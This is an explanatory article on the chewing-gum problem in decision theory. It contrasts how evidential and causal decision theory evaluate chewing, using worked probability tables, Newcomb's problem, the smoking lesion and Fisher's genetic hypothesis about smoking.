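# Evidential and Causal Decision Theory on the Chewing-Gum Problem, and What Each Needs to Know About the Agent's Own Choice

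## What is the chewing-gum problem?

The chewing-gum problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. A gene makes its carriers like chewing gum and also makes them prone to deadly throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Someone who knows this, but does not know whether she carries the gene, has to decide whether to chew. Philosophers use this case, and several older ones like it, to contrast two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would cause, and by that measure she should chew. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what she could expect on learning that she had taken them. Applied simply, it implies that she should not chew, because most people who chew carry the gene.

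Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem this form in a 2010 paper defending timeless decision theory, his alternative to evidential and causal decision theory.

### Two studies and a table

Yudkowsky tells the story in two steps. In the first, a medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, compared with 10% of people who do not. The researchers guess that saliva running down the throat during chewing wears away its defences against bacteria. Anyone who knew only this would have good reason to avoid gum.

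Then a second study appears. Its researchers have tested people for a gene, CGTA, and found that most gum-chewers have it. They break the deaths down by gene as well as by habit:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Abstains | 99% die | 11% die |

In either column the chewers do better. Among carriers, chewing goes with ten fewer deaths in every hundred people, and among non-carriers with three fewer. The first study pointed the other way because it lumped the columns together. Its chewers were mostly carriers, who usually die young with or without gum, and its abstainers were mostly people without the gene. (Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox.)

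The gene is a common cause, a factor that produces two correlated things, neither of which causes the other. Strictly, gum does have some effect on abscesses, but that effect is the opposite of what the correlation suggests, since chewing gum prevents a few deaths.

A table of death rates alone could not establish that gum protects anybody, since another hidden factor might explain the differences within each column. Yudkowsky therefore stipulates that the second team also shows in a test tube that the saliva gum produces can kill the bacteria responsible for abscesses. The team suggests that natural selection gave carriers their taste for gum because they needed the protection. So the agent has no doubts about what causes what, but she doesn't know which version of the gene she has. She has had it since conception, and chewing gum won't change it. A friend who heard that she had decided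 to chew would still have good reason to worry about her, because the decision is evidence that she carries the gene.

### Figures that do not fit

The two studies' figures cannot both be true of the same people. A group's death rate is the average of the rates for its carriers and non-carriers, weighted by how many there are of each, so it must lie between those two rates. The rate for chewers must therefore be between 8% and 89%, but the first study gives 90%. The rate for abstainers must be between 11% and 99%, but the first study gives 10%. Even if every chewer carried the gene and no abstainer did, both of the first study's figures would still be off by one percentage point.

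That slip is harmless, since the argument doesn't depend on the figures being exactly 90 and 10. A second slip matters more. In section 11.1 of the same paper, Yudkowsky writes that chewing gum and throat abscesses are independent given the gene, meaning that once we know whether a person carries the gene, knowing whether she chews gum gives no further information about her chance of an abscess. Both columns of the table contradict this. The remark does hold for an older problem about smoking, which is perhaps where it came from. The table has to be right for gum, because if gum protected nobody, the agent would have no medical reason to chew it and there would be no dilemma about health.

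### How many people carry the gene?

Neither study gives the share of people who carry the gene, or the share of carriers who chew, and without those figures nobody can work out how much a person's chewing reveals about her. Suppose, then, in every calculation from here on, that half of all people carry the gene, that 90% of carriers chew, and that 10% of non-carriers chew. Combined with the death rates in Yudkowsky's table, a population of 10,000 looks like this:

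| | People | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who chew | 4,500 | 4,005 |
| Carriers who abstain | 500 | 495 |
| Non-carriers who chew | 500 | 40 |
| Non-carriers who abstain | 4,500 | 495 |

There are 5,000 chewers, and 4,500 of them carry the gene. The conditional probability of the gene given chewing, written P(gene | chew), is the share of chewers who are carriers, or 0.9. Among the 5,000 abstainers only 500 are carriers, so P(gene | abstain) is 0.1. The same results come out of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of chewing given the gene into the probability of the gene given chewing:

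P(gene | chew) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

P(gene | abstain) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1

In this population, the first study would have found that about 81% of chewers and about 20% of abstainers die of abscesses. These figures are less extreme than 90% and 10%, but they are just as alarming to a chewer, and they are consistent with the table.

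P(gene | chew) and P(chew | gene) both equal 0.9 only because half the population carries the gene. The two can differ widely. If only one person in a hundred carried the gene, with everything else the same, 90% of carriers would still chew, but only about 8% of chewers would be carriers. Chewing would then be mildly bad news instead of very bad news. How strongly an evidential agent should weigh the news against chewing therefore depends on how common the gene is, which the original story doesn't specify.

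### Two ways of weighing an outcome

Decision theorists call an agent's degree of belief her credence and represent it as a probability. If she knows the population figures and regards herself as typical, her credence that she carries the gene will be 0.5 overall, 0.9 on the supposition that she chews, and 0.1 on the supposition that she abstains. These credences depend heavily on the assumption that she is typical, and she may know things about herself, such as whether she craves gum, that the two research teams never recorded.

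The other basic notion is expected utility, the average of the values of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces it with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, having fun and passing at 5, and having fun and failing at −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utility of studying is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

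Dominance is the principle that one should take an option that is better in every possible state, provided one's choice cannot affect which state obtains. A lazier student might misuse it by arguing that she should not study because, whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had the fun. The principle does not apply to her because her choice affects whether she passes. It does apply to the gum-chewer if she sorts the possibilities by gene, since she cannot affect which gene she has, and chewing lowers her risk of death either way.

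The theories differ in how they weight an option's outcomes. EDT weights them by their probability given that one takes the option, while CDT weights them by how far the option would bring them about. Robert Stalnaker proposed a rule like CDT's in his 1972 *Letter to David Lewis*, arguing that deliberation requires the probability that an outcome would follow if one acted, not its probability given the act. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea into a full theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. On their account, a rational person asks what would happen if she performed each act she is considering.

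For the student, the change of weights makes no difference. Studying is a sign that she will pass because it helps her pass, and evidence and causation coincide in this way in most ordinary decisions. They differ when an option is a sign of something it does not cause. An evidential agent (someone who decides by EDT) prefers the option she would be most glad to learn she had taken, while a causal agent (someone who decides by CDT) considers only the effects of each option. In the gum case, the evidential agent puts the probability of having the gene at 0.9 if she chews and 0.1 if she abstains, while the causal agent uses the same probability for both options.

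EDT has its attractions, even if the chewing-gum problem may make it sound like a plain mistake. It needs only credences and values, while CDT also needs a notion of cause, and philosophers have never agreed on what causation is. Schwarz quotes Bertrand Russell, who wanted the word "cause" removed from philosophy altogether. In one famous problem, many people also find the evidential answer more attractive.

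### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Her choice now can't change what is in the boxes.

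| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent takes both boxes, since doing so gets her an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there. An evidential agent takes one box, since people who do so nearly always find a million in it. The predictor need not be very accurate for the evidential agent to prefer one box. If the prediction matches her choice with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes, then taking one box has an evidential expected value of $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both has an evidential expected value of $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher value when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

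It is easy to confuse a conditional probability with its reverse here too. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) suppose a predictor who is "right 90% of the time", and they credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with pointing out that this phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of the people the predictor expects to take one box do so, or that the predictor foresaw the choice of 90% of the people who take one box. An agent needs the second figure to know what her own choice is evidence for, and writers on the problem normally intend that reading.

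Schmidtz and Wright also show that the dominance argument depends on the choice of columns. If the columns are whether the predictor is right or wrong, the payoffs are the same but neither option is better in both columns. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000), and taking both is better if the predictor is wrong ($1,001,000 against nothing). A dominance argument is therefore only as strong as the case for its choice of columns. In their view, that case depends on whether the agent's act influences which state she is in, and a merely statistical connection between the two is not enough.

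Writers disagree about whether the gum-chewer's problem matches the box-chooser's, but they have long discussed the two kinds of case together. The medical kind began outside philosophy.

### From tobacco to gum

Around 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking histories of lung-cancer patients with those of people in hospital for other reasons, and found many more heavy smokers among the cancer patients. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher refused to conclude that smoking was to blame. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher (1957) suggested that the early stages of cancer might lead people to smoke, or that smoking and cancer might have a common cause, "in this case the individual genotype".

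A year later, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) compared the smoking habits of 51 pairs of identical male twins with those of 31 fraternal pairs, all from Germany. The twins had distinctly different habits in 24% of the identical pairs and 51% of the fraternal pairs, so Fisher inferred that genes considerably influence whether and what a man smokes. This supports one part of a common-cause explanation. The explanation also requires that the genes behind smoking produce lung cancer, and for that he had only general evidence that heredity matters in cancer, not evidence about these genes in particular.

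One of Fisher's replies to his critics closely resembles the chewing-gum problem. They had pointed out that people who give up smoking fare like light smokers or non-smokers. Fisher answered that any theory able to explain the original association could be expected to explain this as well. On the genetic theory, people who manage to stop are presumably those whose genes disposed them less strongly to smoke. Stopping would then give a smoker good news about his genes without helping his lungs.

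Fisher was wrong about tobacco. Experiments on dogs, as StatsChat (2013) recounts, showed that smoke could cause cancer, and much later studies of twins and measured genotypes found that genetic differences contribute too little to lung cancer to explain its correlation with smoking. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes an assessment that attributes his error partly to his absorption in genetics and partly to a distrust of any study without randomization, in a field he did not know well. Tobacco companies had meanwhile adopted the genetic explanation, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, however, that believers who reasoned by simple EDT would have quit anyway, because smoking would still have been bad news about their cancer risk.

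Philosophers kept the structure of Fisher's hypothesis, whether or not it was true. Nozick's 1969 essay already contains a similar case, which Schmidtz and Wright retell with names. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease associated with an inclination toward academic life; Tom had neither the disease nor the inclination. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on such grounds. He also acknowledged a flaw in the example in a footnote. Joe's preference for academic life should be as much evidence about his father as his choice of it would be, so once he has noticed the preference, the choice may provide no further evidence. Nozick thought the example needs an inherited tendency that shows up in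 decisions but cannot be inferred from preferences. He was not sure that the details could be worked out coherently.

Gibbard and Harper made famous a case about King Solomon, who wants another man's wife, in a paper already circulating by January 1976. Solomon has read that upbringing and heredity determine whether a king is charismatic, and that uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and to lose their thrones to rebels. Their sneaky, ignoble bearing provokes the revolts, not their unjust acts. Sending for the woman would be a sign that Solomon lacks charisma and is therefore likely to face a revolt, but it would not cause one. Yudkowsky treats his gum story as a version of this case and calls it Solomon's problem.

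Most of the later literature uses an example about smoking instead of one about kings. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the smoking lesion problem to a 1980 work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In their version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent values the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000, the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem. According to the entry on the problem at LessWrong, a site where such puzzles are often discussed, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated once the lesion is held fixed. Yudkowsky wrongly attributed this same independence to chewing gum.

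Yudkowsky replaced the cigarettes because smoking really does cause lung cancer. Readers of the smoking version have to keep setting that fact aside, and may feel that the smoker is a fool for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. Few people have views on gum and throat abscesses. The substitution also changed the problem. Skyrms's smoker stands to gain only some pleasure, which she has to weigh against the fear of a fatal disease, whereas the gum-chewer stands to gain a better chance of escaping the disease that her chewing gives her reason to fear.

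## How does causal decision theory evaluate chewing gum?

A causal agent wants to know how chewing would affect her chance of dying, so she has to separate the gum's effect from what her chewing indicates about her genes. It helps to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. In the gum problem, arrows run from the gene to chewing, from the gene to abscesses, and from chewing to abscesses.

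### Cutting the arrow into gum

The graph breaks the probability of any combination of the three variables into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes:

P(gene, chews, dies) = P(gene) × P(chews | gene) × P(dies | gene, chews)

For carriers who chew and die, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.4005, or 4,005 people in the population of 10,000.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to use such a graph to predict what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains the procedure with a pavement that either rain or a sprinkler may make wet. Someone who sees that the pavement is wet should think it more likely that it has rained, but not if she has just poured water over it herself, because then she knows how it got wet. To represent the pouring, Pearl deletes every arrow that leads into the pavement's wetness,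 along with the factor for its probability given rain and sprinkler. The probability of rain does not change, and only the effects of the wetness do, such as how slippery the pavement is. Pouring the water is an intervention, written do(A).

CDT, in this formulation, treats the agent's choice as an intervention. For the gum-chewer, that means deleting the arrow from the gene to chewing and the factor P(chews | gene). The other two arrows stay. Her credence in the gene therefore remains the same whichever option she considers, and she averages over it:

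P(dies | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

P(dies | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

If she values survival at 1 and death at 0, and cares about nothing else, chewing has an expected utility of 0.515 and abstaining has 0.45, so she should chew.

The 48.5% figure is the death rate to expect among chewers in a randomized trial, and it is much lower than the rate of about 81% among people who choose to chew. Suppose 10,000 people let a coin decide whether they chew. Of the 5,000 who chew, about 2,500 carry the gene and 2,225 of those die, as do 200 of the 2,500 non-carriers. That makes 2,425 deaths, or 48.5%. Among the 5,000 abstainers, 2,475 carriers and 275 non-carriers die, or 55%. The coin makes carriers as common among the chewers as among the abstainers, which is also the effect of deleting the arrow.

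### Any credence in the gene

Nothing in the argument requires the credence to be 0.5. Call it *q*. The agent's risk of death is then

if she chews: 0.89*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) = 0.08 + 0.81*q*

if she abstains: 0.99*q* + 0.11(1 − *q*) = 0.11 + 0.88*q*

and chewing is better by 0.03 + 0.07*q*.

| Credence in the gene | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains | Advantage of chewing |
|---|---|---|---|
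| 0 | 8% | 11% | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 16.1% | 19.8% | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 55% | 6.5 points |
| 0.9 | 80.9% | 90.2% | 9.3 points |
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 10 points |

The advantage is positive in every row, so two causal agents who disagree completely about their genes will both chew. They will have very different expectations of reaching fifty. (Where *q* should come from once an agent foresees her own choice is a separate matter.)

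The value of *q* can matter if the agent cares about more than her health. Suppose she dislikes gum enough to accept up to five extra percentage points of risk to avoid it. She should then chew only if 0.03 + 0.07*q* is more than 0.05, so her credence in the gene must be above 2/7, or about 0.29. If her dislike is worth less than three points, she should chew whatever her credence, and if it is worth more than ten, she should never chew. In Yudkowsky's story, the agent has only her health to consider, so *q* doesn't affect what she should do.

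### Simpson's paradox and the choice of columns

In the population as a whole, 80.9% of chewers die, compared with 19.8% of abstainers, a gap of 61.1 points against gum. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, because the correlation reverses within both subgroups. The reversal is possible only because the two groups have different mixes of genes. 90% of chewers are carriers, compared with 10% of abstainers. If all the chewers had abstained, 90.2% of them would still have died, which is 70.4 points more than the actual abstainers. Their genes account for that whole difference. Gum then reduces the chewers' death rate by 9.3 points, leaving the observed gap of 61.1.

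The arithmetic alone doesn't show which comparison an agent should act on. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the columns stand for a throat inflammation that chewing causes in 90% of people and that 10% of abstainers get anyway. People with the inflammation are still less likely to die if they chew, and so are people without it. But taking up gum would now raise a person's risk of death from 19.8% to 80.9%, because it would probably give her the inflammation. A causal agent should therefore abstain and rely on the overall figures, which were misleading when the columns stood for the gene.

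So the table alone can't support the dominance argument for chewing. The argument also requires that the agent's choice cannot affect which column she is in. That condition holds for the gene, but not for the inflammation or the student's exam result.

In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz distinguishes logical, probabilistic and causal independence, any of which a dominance argument might require. Passing is logically independent of studying, since all four combinations are possible, but not probabilistically or causally independent. The gene is logically and causally independent of chewing, but not probabilistically, because chewing is evidence of the gene. EDT requires columns that are probabilistically independent of the options, while CDT requires columns that are causally independent of them. Each side can therefore accuse the other of the student's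 mistake. An evidential agent will reject a dominance argument with the gene in the columns, and a causal agent who offers her one is assuming that causal independence is enough, which is the point in dispute.

Even within causal decision theory, the dominance argument doesn't apply if the agent thinks her choice might affect whether the gene is active. Suppose she suspects that chewing might switch the gene on, with probability *e*, in somebody born without a working copy. Dominance then fails however small *e* is, but the full causal calculation can still favor chewing. With *q* at 0.5, her risk from chewing becomes 0.485 + 0.405*e*, which is lower than the 0.55 risk from not chewing as long as *e* is less than about 0.16.

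The gum table also differs from a textbook case of dominance because its states do not settle the outcomes. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, describes two conditions that Allan Gibbard placed on the states in a causal agent's table. The agent must be certain that the states do not depend on what she does, and certain of everything good or bad that would accompany each act in each state. The gene meets the first condition but not the second, since a carrier who chews may live or die. So in each column, chewing offers a better gamble but does not guarantee a better outcome.

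### Four ways of writing the theory

Several versions of CDT had appeared by the early 1980s, before Pearl's graphs were applied to the subject. Armendt describes these versions as very much alike in spirit, though with philosophically significant differences. They all recommend chewing gum, but they reach that recommendation from different starting points.

Brian Skyrms's version is the closest to the calculation above. It separates the factors outside the agent's influence, *K*, from those she may influence, *C*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the formula, in which *u* stands for utility:

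EU(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K & A) × u(C & K & A)

The inner sum gives the act's expected value for each setting of the factors the agent can't influence, and the outer sum averages these values, weighted by her credence in each setting. In the gum case, *K* is the presence or absence of the gene, and *C* is death or survival. Skyrms takes the division between factors she can and can't influence as given.

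David Lewis published his version in 1981, in *Causal decision theory*. Its states are dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The gum problem needs only two. On one, her chance of death would be 89% if she chewed and 99% if she abstained; on the other, it would be 8% and 11%. Since the gene settles which is true, she gives them credences *q* and 1 − *q*, and the answer is the same as before. The two versions would look less alike if she also doubted the test-tube experiment, because she would need further hypotheses on which gum did nothing or did harm, and states that specified only the gene would no longer cover her uncertainty.

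Lewis also saw that a causal agent can't use just any set of possibilities as columns. Suppose she uses one column for dying and one for surviving, and gives the columns the same probabilities for both options. If she cares only about survival, chewing and abstaining come out equal. If she also finds gum slightly tiresome, abstaining looks better in both columns. Using dependency hypotheses as the columns avoids this mistake, because they already include whatever difference her choice would make.

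Gibbard and Harper use conditionals about what *would* happen if the agent performed each act, rather than conditional probabilities. Schwarz illustrates the difference with an example from the Second World War. If Nazi Germany had obtained nuclear weapons in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them. But if we learned that Germany did have them, we would conclude that something had stopped him, since we know that he never used them. In the first case we imagine a changed history and follow its consequences, and in the second we add a fact to what we already believe. The gum-chewer has to reason in the first way, by imagining herself chewing, with her genes as they are, and asking whether she would die.

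On this approach there are four possibilities: she would die either way, survive either way, survive only if she chewed, or survive only if she abstained. At *q* = 0.5, the death rates imply that the third is 6.5 percentage points more probable than the fourth, but they don't fix either probability. Gum might save 6.5% of people and kill nobody, in which case chewing is never worse than abstaining. It might instead save 9.5% and kill 3%. Chewing would then not dominate, because some people would have been better off abstaining, but it would still have the higher expected utility.

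All this assumes there is a fact about what would happen to her, even where the gene leaves her fate to chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what can go wrong without that assumption. Somebody offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so buying it would lose you either $99 or $100. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, so you should have no credence in either. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, the same as keeping your money. Lewis and Skyrms avoid this problem by assuming only that the *chances* would be determinate. Later versions by Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow even the chances to be indeterminate.

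The conditionals also need careful reading because ordinary English allows them to run backwards in time. Somebody might say that if the gum-chewer were to abstain, she would probably have been born without the gene. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which argues against CDT, gives the example of a man obsessive about his eight hours of sleep. If he had got up at six instead of eight, we may truly say, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. The paper nevertheless grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the reading they need, on which imagining abstaining doesn't change whether the agent has the gene.

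Pearl's operator takes the causal graph as given, and makes the contrast with EDT easy to see. Yudkowsky sets the two rules side by side, with *x* ranging over outcomes:

EDT: Σ u(x) × P(x | A)

CDT: Σ u(x) × P(x | do(A))

For gum, all four versions give a risk of 0.485 if she chews and 0.55 if she abstains. Gallow proves that Gibbard and Harper's, Lewis's and Skyrms's theories agree under conditions that the gum problem can meet. The conditions are that she cannot influence the gene, that the gene and her act together fix her chance of death, and that she has no advance information about the outcome. Gibbard and Harper's version also requires that there be a fact about whether she would die. Dividing the columns further, say by blood group, would not change the result so long as the finer columns also fixed the chances and contained no such information.

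### Does a causal agent need a theory of causation?

Evidentialists complain that all these formulations depend on the disputed notion of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two motives. Positivists want every scientific term defined in terms of something observable, and they distrust causation because they have no such definition of it. Others, including Richard Jeffrey, want a theory with as few parts as possible. Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT.

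Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT uses a conditional and not the word "cause", and Gallow observes that the earliest versions of the theory hardly mention causation. Brian Hedden has argued that "counterfactual decision theory" is a different and better theory than CDT, while Gallow thinks it is the most popular form of CDT. But changing the name gives the evidentialist little reason to withdraw her objection. The conditionals must not imply that someone who abstained would have had different genes, and she can ask what justifies that reading other than the fact that abstaining does not cause people to lose genes.

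The better reply is that the agent needs some causal knowledge but not an analysis of causation. She needs to know that gum protects against abscesses and doesn't change her genes, and experiments can support both claims. Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with rain and wet pavements. The two occur together, which could be because rain wets pavements, because wet pavements bring rain, or because some third thing causes both. Pouring water on the pavement brings no rain, so the second hypothesis is wrong. Seeding the clouds wets the pavement, so rain itself has an effect on the pavement. Causal claims therefore have observable consequences, as the positivist wanted. They still lack a definition in purely observable terms, since pouring and seeding are themselves ways of causing things. That is a gap in the philosophy of causation, but it gives the agent no reason to doubt that chewing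 gum will leave her genes unchanged.

EDT once had a more technical advantage over CDT, because Ethan Bolker had proved a more satisfactory representation theorem for it than any CDT had. Decision theorists like to support a theory with such a theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules will choose as if she were maximizing expected utility in the theory's sense. Joyce removed CDT's disadvantage by proving a single theorem about belief and preference under a supposition, which serves both theories. The theorem supports EDT when the agent supposes an act evidentially, by adding it to what she believes, and CDT when she supposes it causally, by asking what would follow if she performed it. The causal agent still has to supply the rules for her kind of supposition, so the theorem does not explain what causation is.

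Joyce's result also bears on a different objection to CDT. Schwarz points out that, on a standard theory of utility, an act's evidential expected utility is how desirable the act is. Defenders of CDT therefore seem forced to say that rational people sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts, which sounds odd. Joyce answers that the two theories share an account of value, so people who follow either one can value survival equally when deciding whether to chew gum. The theories disagree about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act.

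## How does evidential decision theory evaluate chewing gum?

An evidential agent agrees with the causal agent that gum protects the throat and does not affect genes, and she also values survival at 1 and death at 0. They differ only in how likely they take the gene to be when evaluating each option, and this difference reverses the verdict.

### Jeffrey's formula

EDT values an option at the utility the agent expects on the condition that she takes it. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, calls this the option's desirability. For any set of states *S* that covers every possibility without overlap,

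des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(S & A)

With the presence and absence of the gene as the states, the risks of death are

P(dies | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

P(dies | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

Chewing therefore has a desirability of 0.191 and abstaining 0.802, so on this simple calculation she should abstain. The causal agent put the same two risks at 0.485 and 0.55.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT so that it differs from Skyrms's formula for CDT in only one term. EDT weights each factor *K* that the agent can't influence by P(K | A) instead of P(K).

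The evidential agent could also ignore genes and use death and survival as her states. The overall death rates among chewers and abstainers are again 0.809 and 0.198. Any other set of states would give the same result.

### The value of a piece of news

Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, condenses the theory into one instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." On this reading, an option's expected utility is its news value, and other pieces of news have a value on the same scale. If the agent regards herself as a typical member of the population, the news would change her chance of survival as follows:

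| What she learns | Her chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 49.7% |
| She will chew | 19.1% |
| She will abstain | 80.2% |
| She carries the gene | 10% |
| She does not carry the gene | 89.3% |

She can choose whether to chew, but not which genes she has. Jeffrey's scale does not depend on that distinction. He notes that people can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they can't affect the weather. In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) develop the same idea in a formal calculus that treats the agent's own act as another observation and updates the probabilities of the outcomes accordingly.

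An evidential agent wants to be alive at fifty, and she values the news that she will abstain because people who abstain usually live that long. The word "news" can mislead by suggesting that she is trying to feel reassured.

### How strong must the correlation be?

Call her credences in the gene given chewing and given abstaining *q*₁ and *q*₀. EDT favors chewing only when

0.08 + 0.81*q*₁ < 0.11 + 0.88*q*₀

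| Credence in the gene if she abstains (*q*₀) | EDT favors chewing if *q*₁ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 |
| 0.3 | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 0.580 |
| 0.8 | 0.906 |

With *q*₀ at 0.1, the evidential agent chews only if chewing raises her credence in the gene by less than five percentage points. In the population, chewers are eighty percentage points more likely than abstainers to carry the gene. A far weaker link would still make her abstain. Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and 54% of carriers chew, compared with 46% of non-carriers. Her risk is then 51.7% if she chews and 51.5% if she abstains, so she abstains.

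Evidential decision theory can advise against chewing even when the gene is rare. If one person in a hundred carries it and the original chewing habits apply, her risk is about 14.8% if she chews and 11.1% if she abstains. The gene has to be rarer than about one in 230 before the gum's protection outweighs the evidence that she carries the gene.

This is because the gene is much more harmful than gum is helpful. Smoking examples work the same way. In one from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10, so an evidential agent gives up smoking if smoking raises her credence in cancer by more than ten percentage points.

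### Which probabilities may she use?

The probabilities in Jeffrey's formula are the agent's own credences, given everything she knows, not frequencies in a population of 10,000. Ahmed illustrates the difference with Red Cadeaux, a horse that ran in the 2011 Melbourne Cup. He had never run in that race before, and his other races had been in very different conditions against very different opponents. There was therefore no record of how often he won in similar races, but people could still be more or less confident that he would win. A frequency can guide an agent's confidence only if she judges that it comes from cases enough like her own.

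The gum-chewer faces a reference-class problem because she belongs to many groups, and the gene may be more closely tied to chewing in some than in others. The people in the two studies formed their habits before anyone had heard of CGTA, whereas she has read the research and is thinking about what to do. Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* uses an invented gene linked to bad decisions to show how far a credence can move as the class narrows. People with no interest in the theory of rational choice never carry the gene, but half of those with an interest do, so someone reading the book starts with a 50% credence that they carry it. However, 49 out of every 50 carriers in that group have a history of poor decisions, so a reader with a good record can put the odds at 50 to 1 against having the gene.

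EDT requires her to take all such steps. According to *Egan and Agents*, she should consider her total evidence, including the evidence her act will provide. Any craving for gum she notices is also part of that evidence, and the tickle defence of EDT starts from this point.

*Um, since when were decision theories for answering epistemic questions?*, a post about the smoking lesion, narrows the reference class to evidential agents. If they all abstain from gum because of the studies, carriers and non-carriers among them behave alike. The correlation that led them to abstain then no longer holds within the group, so abstaining isn't evidence that an agent lacks the gene. If half of them carry it, 55% of them die. An agent who compares herself only with them would have no reason to treat chewing as evidence that she carries the gene, and so should chew.

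That last step isn't justified. If every evidential agent abstains, none of them chew, so the observed frequencies don't determine P(gene | chew) for such agents. The agent might reasonably suspect that an evidential agent who chewed against her own calculations did so because she had the gene. The argument does show that the two studies alone don't determine the evidential verdict. Yudkowsky's worried friend, who knows only that the agent has decided to chew, may be right to use 0.9, but the agent knows more about herself than her friend does. A causal agent has the same trouble finding her reference class, but she doesn't need to find it, because chewing is better whatever her credence that she has the gene.

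Jeffrey noticed a further difficulty with borrowing the population's figures. Together they settle how likely she is to chew:

P(chew) / P(abstain) = [P(chew | gene) × P(gene | abstain)] / [P(abstain | gene) × P(gene | chew)] = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1

So she must be exactly 50% confident that she will chew, and must remain so while she deliberates. But as she reaches a decision, that credence should move towards 0 or 1, so at least one of the borrowed figures has to change. Jeffrey thinks that in ordinary decisions, the probabilities of states given acts stay constant. On Fisher's hypothesis about smoking, the gene's influence on behavior stays constant instead. Jeffrey concluded that a smoker who believes the hypothesis is mostly finding out how her mind is already made up. She may prefer the news that she will quit, but in his view quitting and continuing are not really options for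 her.

### Orders and coins

If a doctor orders all her patients to chew gum, or a coin decides for each of them, as in the randomized trial, chewing reveals nothing about anyone's genes. EDT and CDT then give the same figures and the same answer. An evidential agent would hope for the side of the coin that makes her chew. She reaches this answer by ordinary conditioning, because "I chew because the coin came up heads" is different evidence from "I chew".

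Someone else has to introduce the coin toss, though. If she asks for it, her request may be as much evidence that she is a carrier as reaching for the gum would be, since carriers might be more eager than other people for a chance to chew.

A critic who favors causal decision theory will point out that gum has the same effect on the throat whether she decides to chew it or a coin decides for her. So if gum is worth chewing when the coin decides, the critic will argue, it is also worth chewing when she does.

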